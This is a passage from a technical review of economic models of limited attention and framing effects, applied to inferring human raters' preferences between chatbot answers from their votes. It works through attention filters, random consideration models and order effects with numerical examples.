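A developer who does not want to assume full attention needs menus of three or more answers, shown with and without particular options. Suppose a rater picks A from A, B and C. The developer then shows A with only B, and A with only C. If the rater picks B from the first pair, removing C has changed the choice, so the rater had considered C and prefers A to C. If the rater picks C from the second pair, they prefer A to B by the same reasoning. These three menus can reveal at most these two preferences, and cannot reveal which of B and C the rater prefers.

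Replacing the third answer with another is not enough to identify an answer that the rater considered. Tripathi and colleagues designed a test of this kind for model judges, comparing their preferences between A and B on the menu A, B, C with those on A, B, D. Suppose a judge picks A from the first menu and B from the second. If it had ignored both C and D, it would have considered the same answers on both menus as it does when shown only A and B, and so made the same choice. It must therefore have considered C on the first menu, and so prefer A to C, or D on the second, and so prefer B to D. The choices do not show which, but showing the judge A and B alone would.

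Raters who choose consistently would reveal nothing about their preferences, even with these larger menus. If a rater picks A all three times, they may have considered every option and liked A best, or they may have looked only at A. The theorem lets us infer preferences only from raters whose choices change when an option is removed, so a developer who screened out inconsistent raters would discard the only informative data.

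Noise in raters' choices is a serious problem for the same reason. If raters were as inconsistent as those in the small repeat study of ChatGPT answers, many choices would change by chance when an answer was removed, and each change would seem to reveal a preference. A developer would have to show each menu several times and compare how often raters chose each answer. That comparison calls for models of random attention rather than this theorem.

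### How much the method recovers in practice

In *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, Freer and Nosratabadi (2023) applied the model to an existing experiment at Waseda University in Japan. The experiment used ten plans for paying out 2,400 yen in instalments over five months. Each of the 113 students chose one plan from each of 20 menus, which contained two to eight plans.

Every student's choices fitted the model, but this is hardly evidence for it, because 96% of simulated students who chose at random also fitted. Under the model, the choices of 63% of the students revealed no preferences, and the average across all students was about one comparison out of a possible 45. The theorem identifies no preferences for people who choose as if they had considered everything and had a fixed ranking. Only about a third of these students chose that way, compared with 60% to 78%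 of people in three other experiments that Freer and Nosratabadi cite, so this experiment was a favourable case.

Freer and Nosratabadi then added the assumption that people consider at least two options on every menu.

| Assumption | Students whose choices fit | Random choosers who fit | Share of the 45 comparisons revealed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention filter only | 100% | 96% | About 2% |
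| Attention filter, at least two options considered | 99% | 46% | 20% |
| Full attention | 34% | 0% | 63% |

The added assumption excluded almost none of the students but more than half of the random choosers, and with it, choices revealed about a third of the preferences they would under full attention. It helps because each choice shows that the person prefers the chosen option to at least one other. Suppose someone picks x from x, y and w. They must prefer x to y or x to w. If they also pick y over w, they prefer y to w, so in either case they prefer x to w.

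However, part of the gain comes from pairs, where the added assumption amounts to full attention. That may be reasonable for two payment plans of three numbers each, but it is much less certain for two chatbot answers of several paragraphs each.

### When a shorter menu gets more attention

Some plausible kinds of inattention are not attention filters. Suppose a rater faces three long answers, A, B and C, feels overwhelmed, reads only A and picks it. When we remove C, the task looks manageable, so the rater reads A and B and picks B. Removing an option that the rater had ignored changed what they considered, which an attention filter rules out. An analyst who relied on the theorem would conclude that the rater had considered C and preferred A to it, although the rater never read C and might have liked it best.

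Lleras, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2017), in *When more is less*, study people who overlook good options because the menu is too long. Their model replaces the attention filter with the condition that a person who considers an option on a long menu also considers it on any shorter menu that contains it. Under this condition, the same two choices support a different conclusion. The rater picked A from the long menu, so they considered it there and must also have considered it on the short one. They picked B from the short menu, so they prefer B to A.

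| Assumption about attention | What the rater's switch from A to B reveals when C is removed |
|---|---|
| Removing an ignored option changes nothing (attention filter) | The rater prefers A to C |
| Anything noticed on a long menu is also noticed on a shorter one | The rater prefers B to A |
| Both | The rater prefers B to A and A to C |

Only the second assumption gives the right conclusion about the overwhelmed rater. But that assumption would be wrong for a rater who reads A carefully only when a similar answer appears beside it, as in the account of the attraction effect in which the decoy draws attention to the target.

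If both assumptions hold, they also settle the three-option cycle. The person noticed x when all three options were available, so they must also have noticed it when choosing between x and z. They chose z, so z is their favourite and only the first explanation remains. Carpentiere and Petralia prove a similar result for people who consider only the options that take the least effort to examine. Whenever removing an option changes such a person's choice, they prefer the new choice to the old one and the old one to the removed option.

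Researchers don't yet know which assumption suits people who rate chatbot answers, and choices alone may not settle the question because so many choice patterns fit the assumptions. Records of what raters read could help, and Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest eye-tracking as one source. The mouse-tracking method that de Langis and colleagues used on pairs could also test the filter condition directly. Researchers could show a rater three answers, remove one that the rater never uncovered, and see whether the rater then reads more of the other two.

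Anyone applying an attention filter to raters' votes would have to decide what counts as considering an answer. The filter treats each option as either considered or ignored, but raters in the mouse-tracking study typically read part of both answers. If a half-read answer counts as considered, the model will treat a vote for it as a preference for the whole text, including the part the rater never saw.

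## What can be recovered when attention varies from one choice to the next?

An attention filter describes someone who considers the same options every time they see the same menu. Raters may instead read an answer closely one day and skip it the next, so their choices can vary even if their preferences don't. Economists deal with this by measuring how often people choose each option and how those frequencies change when the menu changes.

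### Independent attention

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, proposed one of the simplest models of this kind. A person has a fixed ranking and notices each option a with its own probability γ(a), whatever else they notice. They choose the best option they notice. If they notice nothing, a default follows, such as leaving the shop without buying. So

P(a chosen from S) = γ(a) · Π (1 − γ(b)), where the product runs over every option b on menu S that the person prefers to a.

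In words, a person chooses a when they notice it and miss everything better.

Suppose everyone prefers answer x to answer y, but people notice x with probability 0.3 and y with probability 0.8. They choose x 30% of the time. They choose y when they notice it and miss x, which happens 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the time. They miss both 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of the time.

If we remove x, the share choosing y rises from 56% to 80%. If we remove y instead, the share choosing x stays at 30%. In this model, removing an option helps only the options ranked below it, so people must prefer x to y. The rise in y's share also gives the probability that people pay attention to x, which is 1 − 0.56/0.8 = 0.3. Manzini and Mariotti proved that choice percentages from every possible menu, including menus with only one option, determine the whole ranking and every attention probability.

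A Bradley-Terry model fitted only to the votes between x and y scores y higher than x by ln(0.56/0.30), or 0.62, and so ranks y first although nobody prefers y.

Now add an answer z that people notice half the time and rank between x and y.

| Menu | Choose x | Choose y | Choose z | Notice nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y | 30% | 56% | – | 14% |
| x, z | 30% | – | 35% | 35% |
| y, z | – | 40% | 50% | 10% |
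| x, y, z | 30% | 28% | 35% | 7% |

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the three pairs would put x last, because x loses to both of the others. Adding z to the first pair reverses the order of x and y: x trails y 30–56 without z but leads 30–28 with it. Independence of irrelevant alternatives rules out such a reversal, but it happens here because z takes votes only from y, the answer below it.

Percentages can also show whether x or z is the favourite in the three-option cycle described earlier, which an attention filter left open. Manzini and Mariotti suggest comparing how often the person picks x with and without z on the menu. When z is removed, x's share will stay the same if x is better and rise if z is better.

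### What a "neither" button could add

In most comparison tasks, the rater has to pick a winner. Manzini and Mariotti consider a version of their model in which a person who notices nothing looks again until they notice something. The votes between x and y then split 35–65, and the ranking can no longer be identified from them. People who prefer x would produce this split if they noticed x with probability 0.3 and y with probability 0.8. So would people who prefer y, if they noticed x with probability 0.5 and y with probability 0.48.

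Their theory suggests a change to feedback forms, though they don't discuss AI training. Suppose raters could press "neither" when they had not taken in either answer, and let N(x, y) be the share who press it for that pair. Three answers, shown in all three pairs, would then be enough to find the attention each receives:

γ(x) = 1 − √(N(x, y) · N(x, z) / N(y, z)).

Each N is the probability of missing one answer times the probability of missing the other, so the terms for y and z cancel. With the figures in the table, the probability of noticing x is 1 − √(0.14 × 0.35 / 0.10) = 0.3. If raters preferred y, they would choose x from the first pair only when they noticed x and missed y, which happens 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the time. They choose x 30% of the time, so they prefer x. We can therefore infer preferences from pairs without assuming that raters weighed both answers.

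One pair with a button is not enough to recover preferences, because the first row of the table also fits people who prefer y and notice it with probability 0.56 and x with probability 0.68. The button's meaning is also unclear, since raters may press it because both answers are bad. Manzini and Mariotti point out that choices cannot distinguish a person who overlooks an option from one who is not "in the mood" for it. If raters press the button because they reject both answers, only 30% find x acceptable and 80% find y acceptable, so the same data would support the opposite decision, and a developer should prefer y. A label such as "I did not read enough to judge" would be clearer, but paid raters have good reason not to press it.

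The model also fails if noticing one answer affects the chance of noticing another, as happens when a rater finds a good answer and stops reading. Letting attention vary freely with the menu does not solve this problem. Manzini and Mariotti proved that almost any choices then fit every ranking, as they do under unlimited inattention.

### Logit attention

In 2016 the economists Richard Brady and John Rehbeck proposed a model called logit attention, which includes independent attention as a special case but also allows some dependence between options. Each consideration set has a weight, and the probability that a person considers a set is its weight divided by the total weight of all the sets that can be formed from the menu.

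Suppose people notice nothing 70% of the time when x is alone, 20% when y is alone, and 18% when both are present. Give "nothing" a weight of 1. The total weight on a menu is then 1 divided by the share who notice nothing, which is 1.43 for x alone, 5 for y alone and 5.56 for the pair. This leaves a weight of 0.43 for considering only x, 4 for only y, and 5.56 − 1 − 0.43 − 4 = 0.13 for both. When both answers are present, people consider both about 2% of the time, compared with 24% under independence. The only evidence separating the two cases is the share who notice nothing when both are present, which is 18% here and 14% under independence, so a developer would need a lot of data to tell them apart.

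*Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* (Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues, 2018) tested these models on 12,297 choices between gambles, made by 2,135 people recruited online. The experiment covered every possible menu. To understand the gambles, people had to solve a small puzzle, which came in three levels of difficulty. They could always take a default that needed no effort but was worse than the alternatives.

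When the researchers pooled the three levels of difficulty, they rejected the standard random utility model, in which tastes differ but everyone weighs every option. They could not reject logit attention with varied tastes. They rejected independent attention at the medium and low levels, but not at the high one. Logit attention could also explain all three levels with the same mix of tastes, as it should if only the puzzle changed. Random utility could not, even though it fitted the easy and hard versions well separately. A good fit in one setting is therefore weak evidence that a model has identified people's real preferences.

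The estimated share of people who might be choosing badly because they had not considered every option was 24% with hard puzzles, 17% with medium ones and 4% with easy ones. Making answers easier to examine might help raters in a similar way. But the estimates depend on the logit rule and on a particular theory of how people value gambles. Recovering tastes also requires some people to consider the full menu. Recovering attention requires a default option and observed choices from every menu, which is feasible for a handful of gambles but not for thousands of chatbot answers.

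### Monotonic attention

Assuming the wrong attention rule can distort inferred preferences as much as ignoring attention. *A Random Attention Model* (Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues, 2017) describes an online shopper who likes product c best, then a, then b. The shopper uses different devices and search engines, which show different numbers of results and usually list c last. Logit attention fits the resulting choices perfectly, but it implies that c is the shopper's least favourite product.

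Cattaneo and colleagues replace specific rules about attention with one condition, monotonic attention, which requires that removing an option not make people less likely to consider any set that excluded it. Independent attention, logit attention and attention filters all satisfy this condition.

Under this condition, if a person chooses a less often after we remove b, they prefer a to b. Removing b should not reduce how often they choose a without considering b, so the lost choices must come from occasions when they weighed both and picked a. In the shopping example, removing b cuts a's share of choices from 50% to 15%, so the method correctly finds that the shopper prefers a to b, but it draws no conclusion about c.

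This method deals with the noise that was a problem for the deterministic theorem, because it relies on a change in percentages, not a single switch. A researcher would have to show each menu about 40 times to measure a fall like the one in the attraction-effect experiment, from 66% to 44%, with a margin of two standard errors. One rater could hardly judge the same answers 40 times without remembering them. Pooling raters is easier, but Cattaneo and colleagues allow it only if the raters share a ranking and differ in attention alone. If tastes differ, a fall shows only that some raters prefer a to b.

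The method often recovers no preferences. In the table of x, y and z, no answer's share falls when another answer is removed, so assuming monotonic attention alone gives us none of the ranking. The full ranking we recovered under independent attention depended entirely on the independence assumption.

Cattaneo and colleagues add a condition for pairs that is closer to what AI developers need. Choose a threshold φ of at least ½, and assume that

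P(weighs both) ≥ ((1 − φ)/φ) · P(weighs only a), and the same for b.

Then if more than a share φ of choices go to a, raters prefer a to b. At φ = ½, the condition requires that raters weigh both answers at least as often as they weigh only a, and at least as often as they weigh only b. A simple majority is then enough to infer which answer they prefer. This condition is much weaker than assuming that raters always read both answers, but the inference still requires them to share a ranking.

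The example of x and y fails even this weaker test. People weigh both answers 24% of the time and only y 56% of the time, so the condition holds only for thresholds of 0.7 or more. Among people who make a choice, 65% choose y. This is below 0.7, so a developer who knew the right threshold would draw no conclusion. A developer who relied on a simple majority would wrongly pick y. Developers cannot determine the right threshold from votes on pairs, so they would need other evidence, such as records of what raters read.

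### When only the size of the consideration set is known

Attention may also depend on preference. A rater who cares about accuracy may read long answers more carefully than one who cares about tone. Barseghyan and colleagues, whose study of car insurance appeared earlier, allow attention to depend on preference in any way. They assume only that everyone weighs at least κ of the n options on the menu. A person's choice must then be among their n − κ + 1 best options, because any better option must be one they did not weigh, and there are at most n − κ of those.

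Suppose raters see three answers, weigh at least two, and give 50% of their votes to A, 40% to B and 10% to C. Nobody votes for the answer they rank last, because they have weighed at least one they prefer. So at most 50% of raters rank A last, at most 60% rank B last and at most 90% rank C last. The votes don't establish which answer is most often ranked first, since C could be everyone's favourite if 90% of raters happened to miss it.

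The ranges are narrower when researchers know more about how preferences work. The insurance options differed only in price and deductible, and Barseghyan and colleagues assumed that households differed in risk aversion. They found that low average risk aversion could explain the choices, with at least a quarter of households effectively indifferent to risk. Chatbot answers differ in many more ways, so comparable assumptions about raters would be harder to defend.

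Molinari describes a general method for reporting such results, which starts with what can be concluded from the data alone, then adds assumptions and states how far each one narrows the range of possible conclusions. For the three answers above, a developer could report what follows if raters weigh at least two of them and what follows if they weigh all three. Readers could then see how much of the conclusion came from the votes rather than the assumptions.

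### Changing an option's value without changing attention

A researcher can learn more about preferences by finding a variable that affects how good an option is but not whether people consider it. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle, 2021) shows how such a variable can identify the full distribution of preferences under almost any rule of attention.

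Suppose raters choose between two answers, A and B, and a developer could make A steadily better or worse without affecting who reads it. When A is so good that everyone who reads both answers prefers it, it wins 85% of votes. When A is so bad that no one who reads both prefers it, it still wins 25%. Those 25% must read only A, and the 15% who never choose A must read only B, which leaves 60% who read both. If the original version of A wins 52% of votes, then (52 − 25)/60 = 45% of the raters who read both prefer A. The other 55% of them prefer B, even though A wins the overall vote.

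The method requires the change in value to be unrelated to raters' tastes and large enough to make everyone prefer the option or everyone reject it. Tastes must also vary along a single scale, such as aversion to risk, with preference between two options switching at one point on it. In the simplest version, attention must be unrelated to taste too, though Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle relax this in several ways. Inserting factual errors deep in an answer might come close to meeting these requirements, but an error in the first line would not, because a rater who spots it may stop reading.

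They applied the method to household insurance, using differences in the base price each household faced. They found some evidence that attention depends on taste: people indifferent to risk considered each of the safer policies 15% less often than extremely risk-averse people did. They also concluded that households were strongly averse to risk on average, whereas the earlier study, which assumed only that people considered some minimum number of options, found that low risk aversion could explain the data. Different assumptions about attention may not fully explain this disagreement, because the earlier study used only car collision cover and theirs used three types of insurance.

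Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) object in *What do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* that such restrictions are often questionable, since a price may itself attract attention. Their method lets the same variable affect both attention and value. It relies on a symmetry in standard models of full attention, where raising the price of option A by a dollar sends as many people to B as raising the price of B by a dollar sends to A. If the two effects differ, a change in attention may be the reason.

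Suppose customers stay with their current insurance plan unless a price rise prompts them to look around, and 10% now choose a rival plan. A $1 rise in the current plan's price adds 0.9 percentage points to the rival's share, but a $1 rise in the rival's price adds only 0.4 points to the current plan's share. Dividing the 0.5-point gap by the rival's 10% share shows that the rise in the current plan's price increased the number of people looking around by 5%. To find how many were looking before the rise, a researcher must also assume, for example, that everyone would look if the price rose far enough.

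Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested the method on 7,450 choices that 149 Yale students made among goods from the university bookstore. Each screen showed a random selection from ten goods, and expensive goods appeared more often. A standard model, fitted as if the students had considered all ten, gave a price effect of −0.054. When the researchers restricted the model to the goods on screen, the estimate was −0.173. Without that restriction, the frequent display of expensive goods looked like a tolerance of high prices, and rarely shown goods looked unpopular. The new method, using only choices and prices, gave −0.157 or −0.196, depending on how the researchers fitted it.

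The researchers generated the selections with the same rule of independent attention that the method assumes, so the experiment shows that the method can work when that rule holds, but not that people's attention follows it. The method fails if unobserved influences on attention and value are related, or if something unobserved draws attention to several options at once. It also needs a feature like price, which varies measurably and matters equally whichever option has it, and chatbot answers have no obvious equivalent.

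Abaluck and Adams-Prassl recommend using records of what people looked at to predict which options they considered, rather than as a direct measure of consideration.

### Rankings from memory

In some tasks, people name their favourites from a range too large for anyone to review. *When the Universe is Too Big* (Aoki-Sherwood, Bregou and colleagues, 2025) models such a person as first drawing a consideration set at random and then ranking its best members. The ranking follows the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Boltzmann rule by applying it repeatedly, first to the whole consideration set and then to what remains after each pick.

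People's rankings of items do not determine how often they consider each one, even if a researcher knows how much they value every item. If all items are equally good and people are equally likely to think of each, every ranking is equally common whether people think of a tenth of the items or nine tenths.

The rankings still limit what the consideration probabilities can be. If a less valued item appears in people's lists more often than a more valued one, people must consider it more often. Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues proved bounds on the relative sizes of these probabilities. When the items' values are known and the average size of the consideration set meets a condition, they also proved upper and lower bounds on each probability.

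The values have to be estimated from other data. Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues used a psychology experiment with two ranking tasks. They knew which items people had considered in one task, so they could estimate values from that task and use them to interpret the other. A developer could borrow this design by asking raters to rank a fixed list of answers and then to propose good answers of their own. That would help show which kinds of answer raters value but seldom think of. The bounds calculated from these values would be wrong if raters applied different standards in the two tasks.

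### Attention to attributes

Like attention filters, all these models treat an option as either considered or ignored. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) instead models attention to an option's separate attributes, such as accuracy or layout. The theory is about consumers, but it may suit long text answers better than a model of attention to whole options.

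In Basu Mallik and colleagues' main example, recast here as a choice between chatbot answers, a person attends to accuracy with probability 0.6 and to layout with probability 0.9. The person ranks three answers separately on each attribute. The researchers propose two rules for turning these probabilities and rankings into choices.

| Answer | Rank on accuracy | Rank on layout | Chosen, multiplicative rule | Chosen, additive rule |
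|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 3% | 30% |
| y | 2 | 1 | 18% | 32.5% |
| z | 3 | 3 | 1% | 12.5% |
| None | – | – | 78% | 25% |

Under the multiplicative rule, an answer gains only from coming first on an attribute. For x, the rule multiplies the 0.6 chance of attending to accuracy by the 0.1 chance of ignoring layout, then divides by the number of other answers, which gives 0.6 × 0.1/2 = 0.03. The rule implies that people usually choose nothing, because they tend to notice both attributes, which favor different answers. It may describe shoppers who put off a decision, but it is hard to apply to raters who have to choose.

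The additive rule gives an option credit for any rank on an attribute, here ½ for first place, ⅓ for second and ⅙ for third. It multiplies each credit by the attention to that attribute and averages the results, so x gets (0.6 × ½ + 0.9 × ⅓)/2 = 0.3. Unlike the multiplicative rule, it can produce the attraction effect without any change in the relevant attributes. The additive rule cannot produce the compromise effect, in which people favour a middle option over two extremes.

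Basu Mallik and colleagues proved that, under either rule, choices determine the attention probabilities and the ranking on each attribute, but they have not tested either rule on real choices. Even if one is right, it doesn't show how much the rater cares about accuracy compared with layout. With full attention to both, the additive rule would give x and y the same 42%, but only because it treats the two attributes as equally important. Describing a rater who would never trade accuracy for layout requires a different model.

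The proof also requires choices made when only one attribute is relevant. A developer could ask raters to judge accuracy alone, but the request would draw their attention to accuracy, so their answers could not show how often they check it unprompted.

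## How can a preference be separated from the effect of a frame?

One way to learn why a rater made a choice is to remove an answer from the menu. Another is to keep the same answers and change the frame, for instance by swapping their order.

Salant and Rubinstein (2008) formally defined a frame. They replace the usual choice from a set of options A with a choice from a pair (A, f). The frame f is information that a person can observe and that affects their choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. Their examples include the order of candidates on a ballot and the option an online shop preselects.

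Knowing the frame can separate preference from attention. In one of Salant and Rubinstein's models, a person notices options in a fixed order and has time to consider only the first few. Suppose a rater notices answer A first but prefers B. They choose A when they have time for one answer and B when they have time for two. Someone who notices B first and prefers A would also choose each answer some of the time, so the choices alone don't show which answer the rater prefers. If the record also shows how many answers the rater considered, the choices made after considering both reveal the preference.

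This works because we know that a rater who considers both answers is in a better position to choose. But neither order of two answers puts a rater in a better position than the other, and most raters see a pair in only one order. Showing them the pair again in the other order may not help if they remember their first verdict. For this reason *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation evaluation, tested position bias in language models but not in its human annotators.

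Goldin and Reck worked out what a researcher can infer when each person makes one choice under one frame and nobody knows which frame is better (*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, 2018; final version in the *Journal of Political Economy*, 2020).

### Four assumptions

Suppose raters choose between answers X and Y, and some see X first while others see Y first. Let Dᵢ be 1 if rater i sees X first and 0 if they see Y first. Let cᵢ(1) be the choice they would make with X first and cᵢ(0) the choice they would make with Y first, coded as 1 for X and 0 for Y. Let c*ᵢ be the answer they actually prefer, coded the same way. The data contain only Dᵢ and the choice rater i made in the order they saw.

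| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Frame separability | c*ᵢ does not depend on D | The order does not change which answer a rater prefers |
| Frame exogeneity | (cᵢ(0), cᵢ(1)) is independent of Dᵢ | The order a rater sees is unrelated to how they would choose |
| Consistency principle | If cᵢ(0) = cᵢ(1), both equal c*ᵢ | A rater who would choose the same answer in both orders prefers that answer |
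| Frame monotonicity | cᵢ(1) ≥ cᵢ(0) for every i | Moving an answer to first place never makes a rater less likely to choose it |

The first assumption determines what counts as a frame. Someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer is not showing a framing effect, because the season changes what they want.

Random assignment guarantees the second assumption. *SIPO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, did this by randomising the side on which each model's output appeared in every comparison. The HelpSteer2 data described earlier may violate the assumption, because better models may have written more of the second answers.

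The third assumption weakens the usual one, that everyone prefers what they choose. That cannot be true if order changes some people's choices, so Goldin and Reck assume it only for frame-consistent people, whose choices would be the same under every frame studied.

### Estimating the preferences of frame-consistent raters

Suppose 65% of raters choose X when it comes first and 40% choose it when it comes second. Goldin and Reck use the same invented percentages for an imaginary internet company whose customers share their data more often when sharing is the default.

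Frame monotonicity implies that a rater who chooses X when it comes second would also choose it if it came first. This rater is therefore frame-consistent and, by the consistency principle, prefers X. Every frame-consistent rater who prefers X would also choose it when it comes second, so the 40% who choose X in that position are exactly the frame-consistent raters who prefer X. By the same reasoning, the 35% who choose Y when X comes first are the frame-consistent raters who prefer Y. We can add the two percentages because random assignment gives both groups the same mix of people.

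With s₁ for the share who choose X when it is first and s₀ for the share who choose it when it is second,

share of raters who are frame-consistent = s₀ + (1 − s₁) = 0.40 + 0.35 = 75%,

share of frame-consistent raters who prefer X = s₀ / (s₀ + 1 − s₁) = 0.40 / 0.75 = 53%.

The other 25% choose whichever answer comes first. If none of them prefers X, 40% of all raters prefer it. If all of them do, the figure is 65%. The four assumptions alone do not narrow this range.

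We can make these calculations without knowing which raters are frame-consistent. A rater who picks X when it is listed first may prefer X or may be following the order.

The estimate is less precise than an ordinary vote share. With 100 raters in each order, its standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, according to the formula in the online appendix to Goldin and Reck's paper. A developer would need about 750 raters in each order for an estimate of 53% to be two standard errors from an even split.

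### Raters who favour the second answer

Frame monotonicity fails if some raters choose whichever answer comes second. Goldin and Reck call such people frame-defiers. At most 35% of the raters in the example can be frame-defiers, because every frame-defier would choose Y when X comes first, and only 35% of raters do so.

In that extreme case, the 40% of raters who choose X in second place would include the 35% who are frame-defiers, so only 5% would be frame-consistent and prefer X. Everyone else's choice would depend on the order. Anywhere from 5% to 100% of the population could then prefer X, compared with 40% to 65% under all four assumptions.

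We would still know that at least 53% of frame-consistent raters prefer X. The estimator wrongly counts half of the frame-defiers as preferring X and half as preferring Y, which moves its result towards 50%. The true figure is therefore at least as far from 50% as the estimate.

Frame-defiers can even obscure the majority's preference. Suppose 70% of raters choose X when it comes first and 55% when it comes second. X gets a majority in either order, but up to 30% of raters could be frame-defiers, so as few as 25% might prefer X.

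An average order effect of zero does not rule out order effects on individual raters. De Langis and colleagues found no overall tendency to choose the first or second answer (p = 0.593). Order may have affected none of their raters, or it may have pushed some towards the first answer and an equal number towards the second. As described earlier, the model judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested did not all favour the same position.

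A small, known share of frame-defiers changes the estimates only slightly. If 4% of the raters in the example were frame-defiers, the estimate for frame-consistent raters would rise from 53% to 54%, and the range for the population would widen to 36–69%. A developer could estimate this share by showing some raters the same pair in both orders, with enough time between them that the raters forget their first answer.

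### Why randomising the order is not enough

Developers often randomise the order of answers and pool the votes. This keeps order from favouring either answer on average, but it can make opinion look more evenly divided than it is.

Suppose 95% of raters choose X when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. Pooling equal numbers of votes from each order gives X 77.5%. Under the four assumptions, 60% of raters choose X in either order, 5% choose Y in either order, and 35% choose whichever option comes first. So 60/65, or 92%, of frame-consistent raters prefer X. The pooled figure is lower because it includes the raters who follow the order, whose votes split evenly between X and Y.

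A Bradley-Terry learner would compute a score gap of 1.24 from the pooled votes and 2.48 from the frame-consistent raters. The difference could also affect which data a developer keeps, because a rule that discards pairs with less than 80% agreement would discard this pair based on the pooled votes. Goldin and Reck make a similar point about referendums that need more than a simple majority, where randomising the wording could change the result.

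*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found the same compression towards 50% in language models that chose between texts written by people and by models. The share of verdicts that depended on the order of the texts ranged from 8% to 84% across 27 runs, with a median of 40%. At that median, the model's text could receive at most 80% of the verdicts pooled across both orders, made up of the 60% that don't depend on order and half of the 40% that do.

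The share of the whole population that prefers X could be anywhere from 60% to 95%. It is 77.5%, the pooled figure, only if exactly half of the order-followers prefer X, and 92% only if order-followers prefer X at the same rate as everyone else.

A developer who believes that order-followers have no preference worth counting could stop at 92%. That would be reasonable if the view discussed earlier is right and some people form a preference only when asked. Otherwise, the developer needs to know who follows the order and why.

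### Limited attention and close calls

Goldin and Reck show that limited attention could produce order-followers. In their model, a person chooses between two options, one of which is the default, D, the option they get by doing nothing. Let Γᵢ(D) be the set of options that person i considers when D is the default. For an active person, this set contains both options, and they take the one they prefer. For a passive person, it contains only D, so they take D.

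This model satisfies both assumptions about behaviour. Anyone who rejects the default must have considered both options, so they prefer the one they chose. If that option became the default, they would still choose it, whether or not they considered the other. The same reasoning applies to a rater who sometimes reads only the first answer and chooses it.

Other kinds of limited attention violate frame monotonicity. Salant and Rubinstein describe "satisficing", an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, in which a person takes the first satisfactory option on a list, or the last one if none is satisfactory. With two answers, a lenient rater who finds both satisfactory chooses the first. A strict rater who finds neither satisfactory chooses the second, and is therefore a frame-defier.

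Whether people pay attention may also depend on what is at stake. In another version of Goldin and Reck's model, a person considers the alternative only if the gain from choosing well exceeds the effort. The frame then mostly affects people who find the options almost equal, while those who care a great deal about the choice resist it. As a result, the preferences of frame-consistent people are a poor guide to everyone else's.

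Some evidence supports this pattern. As described earlier, model judges were most inconsistent on essays of similar quality. *Adaptive Choice Biases in Mice and Humans* (Treviño, Medina-Coss y León and Haro, 2020) found that individuals had stable tendencies to favour one side in visual tasks, and that these tendencies weakened when the options were easier to tell apart. This result is only suggestive, because judging images is much simpler than judging long answers.

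To apply the close-calls model to the case with 95% and 60%, suppose that the strength of preference for X over Y is normally distributed across raters, and that everyone follows the order when their preference is weaker than the same threshold. The model then fits the votes only if 83% of all raters, and 65% of order-followers, prefer X. If following the order is instead a personal habit unrelated to taste, 92% of each group must prefer X. The votes fit both explanations equally well.

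Which people a frame affects can also depend on the frame. In *Different defaults affect different groups differently*, de Bresser and Knoef (2025) tested two defaults in a randomised Dutch survey about pension saving. Each raised the share choosing the default option by 22 percentage points. Defaulting people into suspending contributions for three years had the most effect on those with low incomes and high pension entitlements, while defaulting them into doubling contributions had more effect on patient people and especially on impulsive ones. A developer therefore cannot assume that order-followers are a random sample of raters.

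### Adjusting for who follows the frame

Goldin and Reck propose two ways to estimate the preferences of the whole population. The first adjusts for observable traits. It assumes that frame-consistent people and order-followers with the same traits have the same preferences on average.

Suppose half of the raters in the first example are experts and half are novices. The figures are again invented.

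| | Experts | Novices | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose X when it is first | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Choose X when it is second | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Frame-consistent | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Frame-consistent raters who prefer X | 44% | 67% | 53% |

Experts are less likely to follow the order and less likely to prefer X, so the overall figure of 53% gives them too much weight. Applying each group's figure to all its members gives (44% + 67%)/2, or about 56%, for the population. This estimate would be wrong if, for example, the novices who follow the order dislike X more than other novices do.

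The second approach changes how easily the frame sways people without changing what they want. Goldin and Reck call such a change a decision quality instrument. For example, they suggest altering the time pressure, the complexity of the choice or the strength of the frame, or asking some people to memorise a ten-digit number before they choose.

Suppose the original raters voted under a tight deadline, and the developer gives a random group of raters more time. The percentages below come from the imaginary internet company that Goldin and Reck use to illustrate the method.

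| | Little time | More time |
|---|---|---|
| Choose X when it is first | 65% | 50% |
| Choose X when it is second | 40% | 45% |
| Frame-consistent | 75% | 95% |
| Frame-consistent raters who prefer X | 53% | 47% |

Extra time increases the share of frame-consistent raters by 20 percentage points. The share choosing X when it appears second rises by 5 points, so 5/20, or 25%, of the newly consistent raters prefer X. Among raters who were consistent without the extra time, 53% prefer X.

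The votes cast with more time also narrow the range for the population to between 45% and 50%, so X does not have a majority. To get a single figure, a researcher has to assume how preferences change as more people become consistent. If the trend from 53% to 47% continues in a straight line until every rater is consistent, the figure is about 46%.

This method assumes that extra time makes no rater more likely to follow the order. It also needs a lot of data. With 1,000 raters in each of the four groups, the standard error of the 25% figure would be about 9 percentage points.

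Extra time may also help raters find an error in X that they would have missed in either order. Some raters who had consistently chosen X would then switch to Y, and the calculation would wrongly count their switch as evidence about order-followers. Goldin and Reck suggest checking whether the same intervention changes choices in a setting with no framing effect. If it does, it is probably changing more than people's susceptibility to the frame.

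### Enrolment in a pension plan

Goldin and Reck applied their method to employees of a large American health care and insurance firm, using data from a 2001 study by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea. Until April 1998, new employees joined the firm's pension plan only if they signed up. After that, the firm enrolled them automatically unless they opted out. Enrolment was 49.1% among 4,185 employees hired under the first policy and 85.9% among 5,702 hired under the second.

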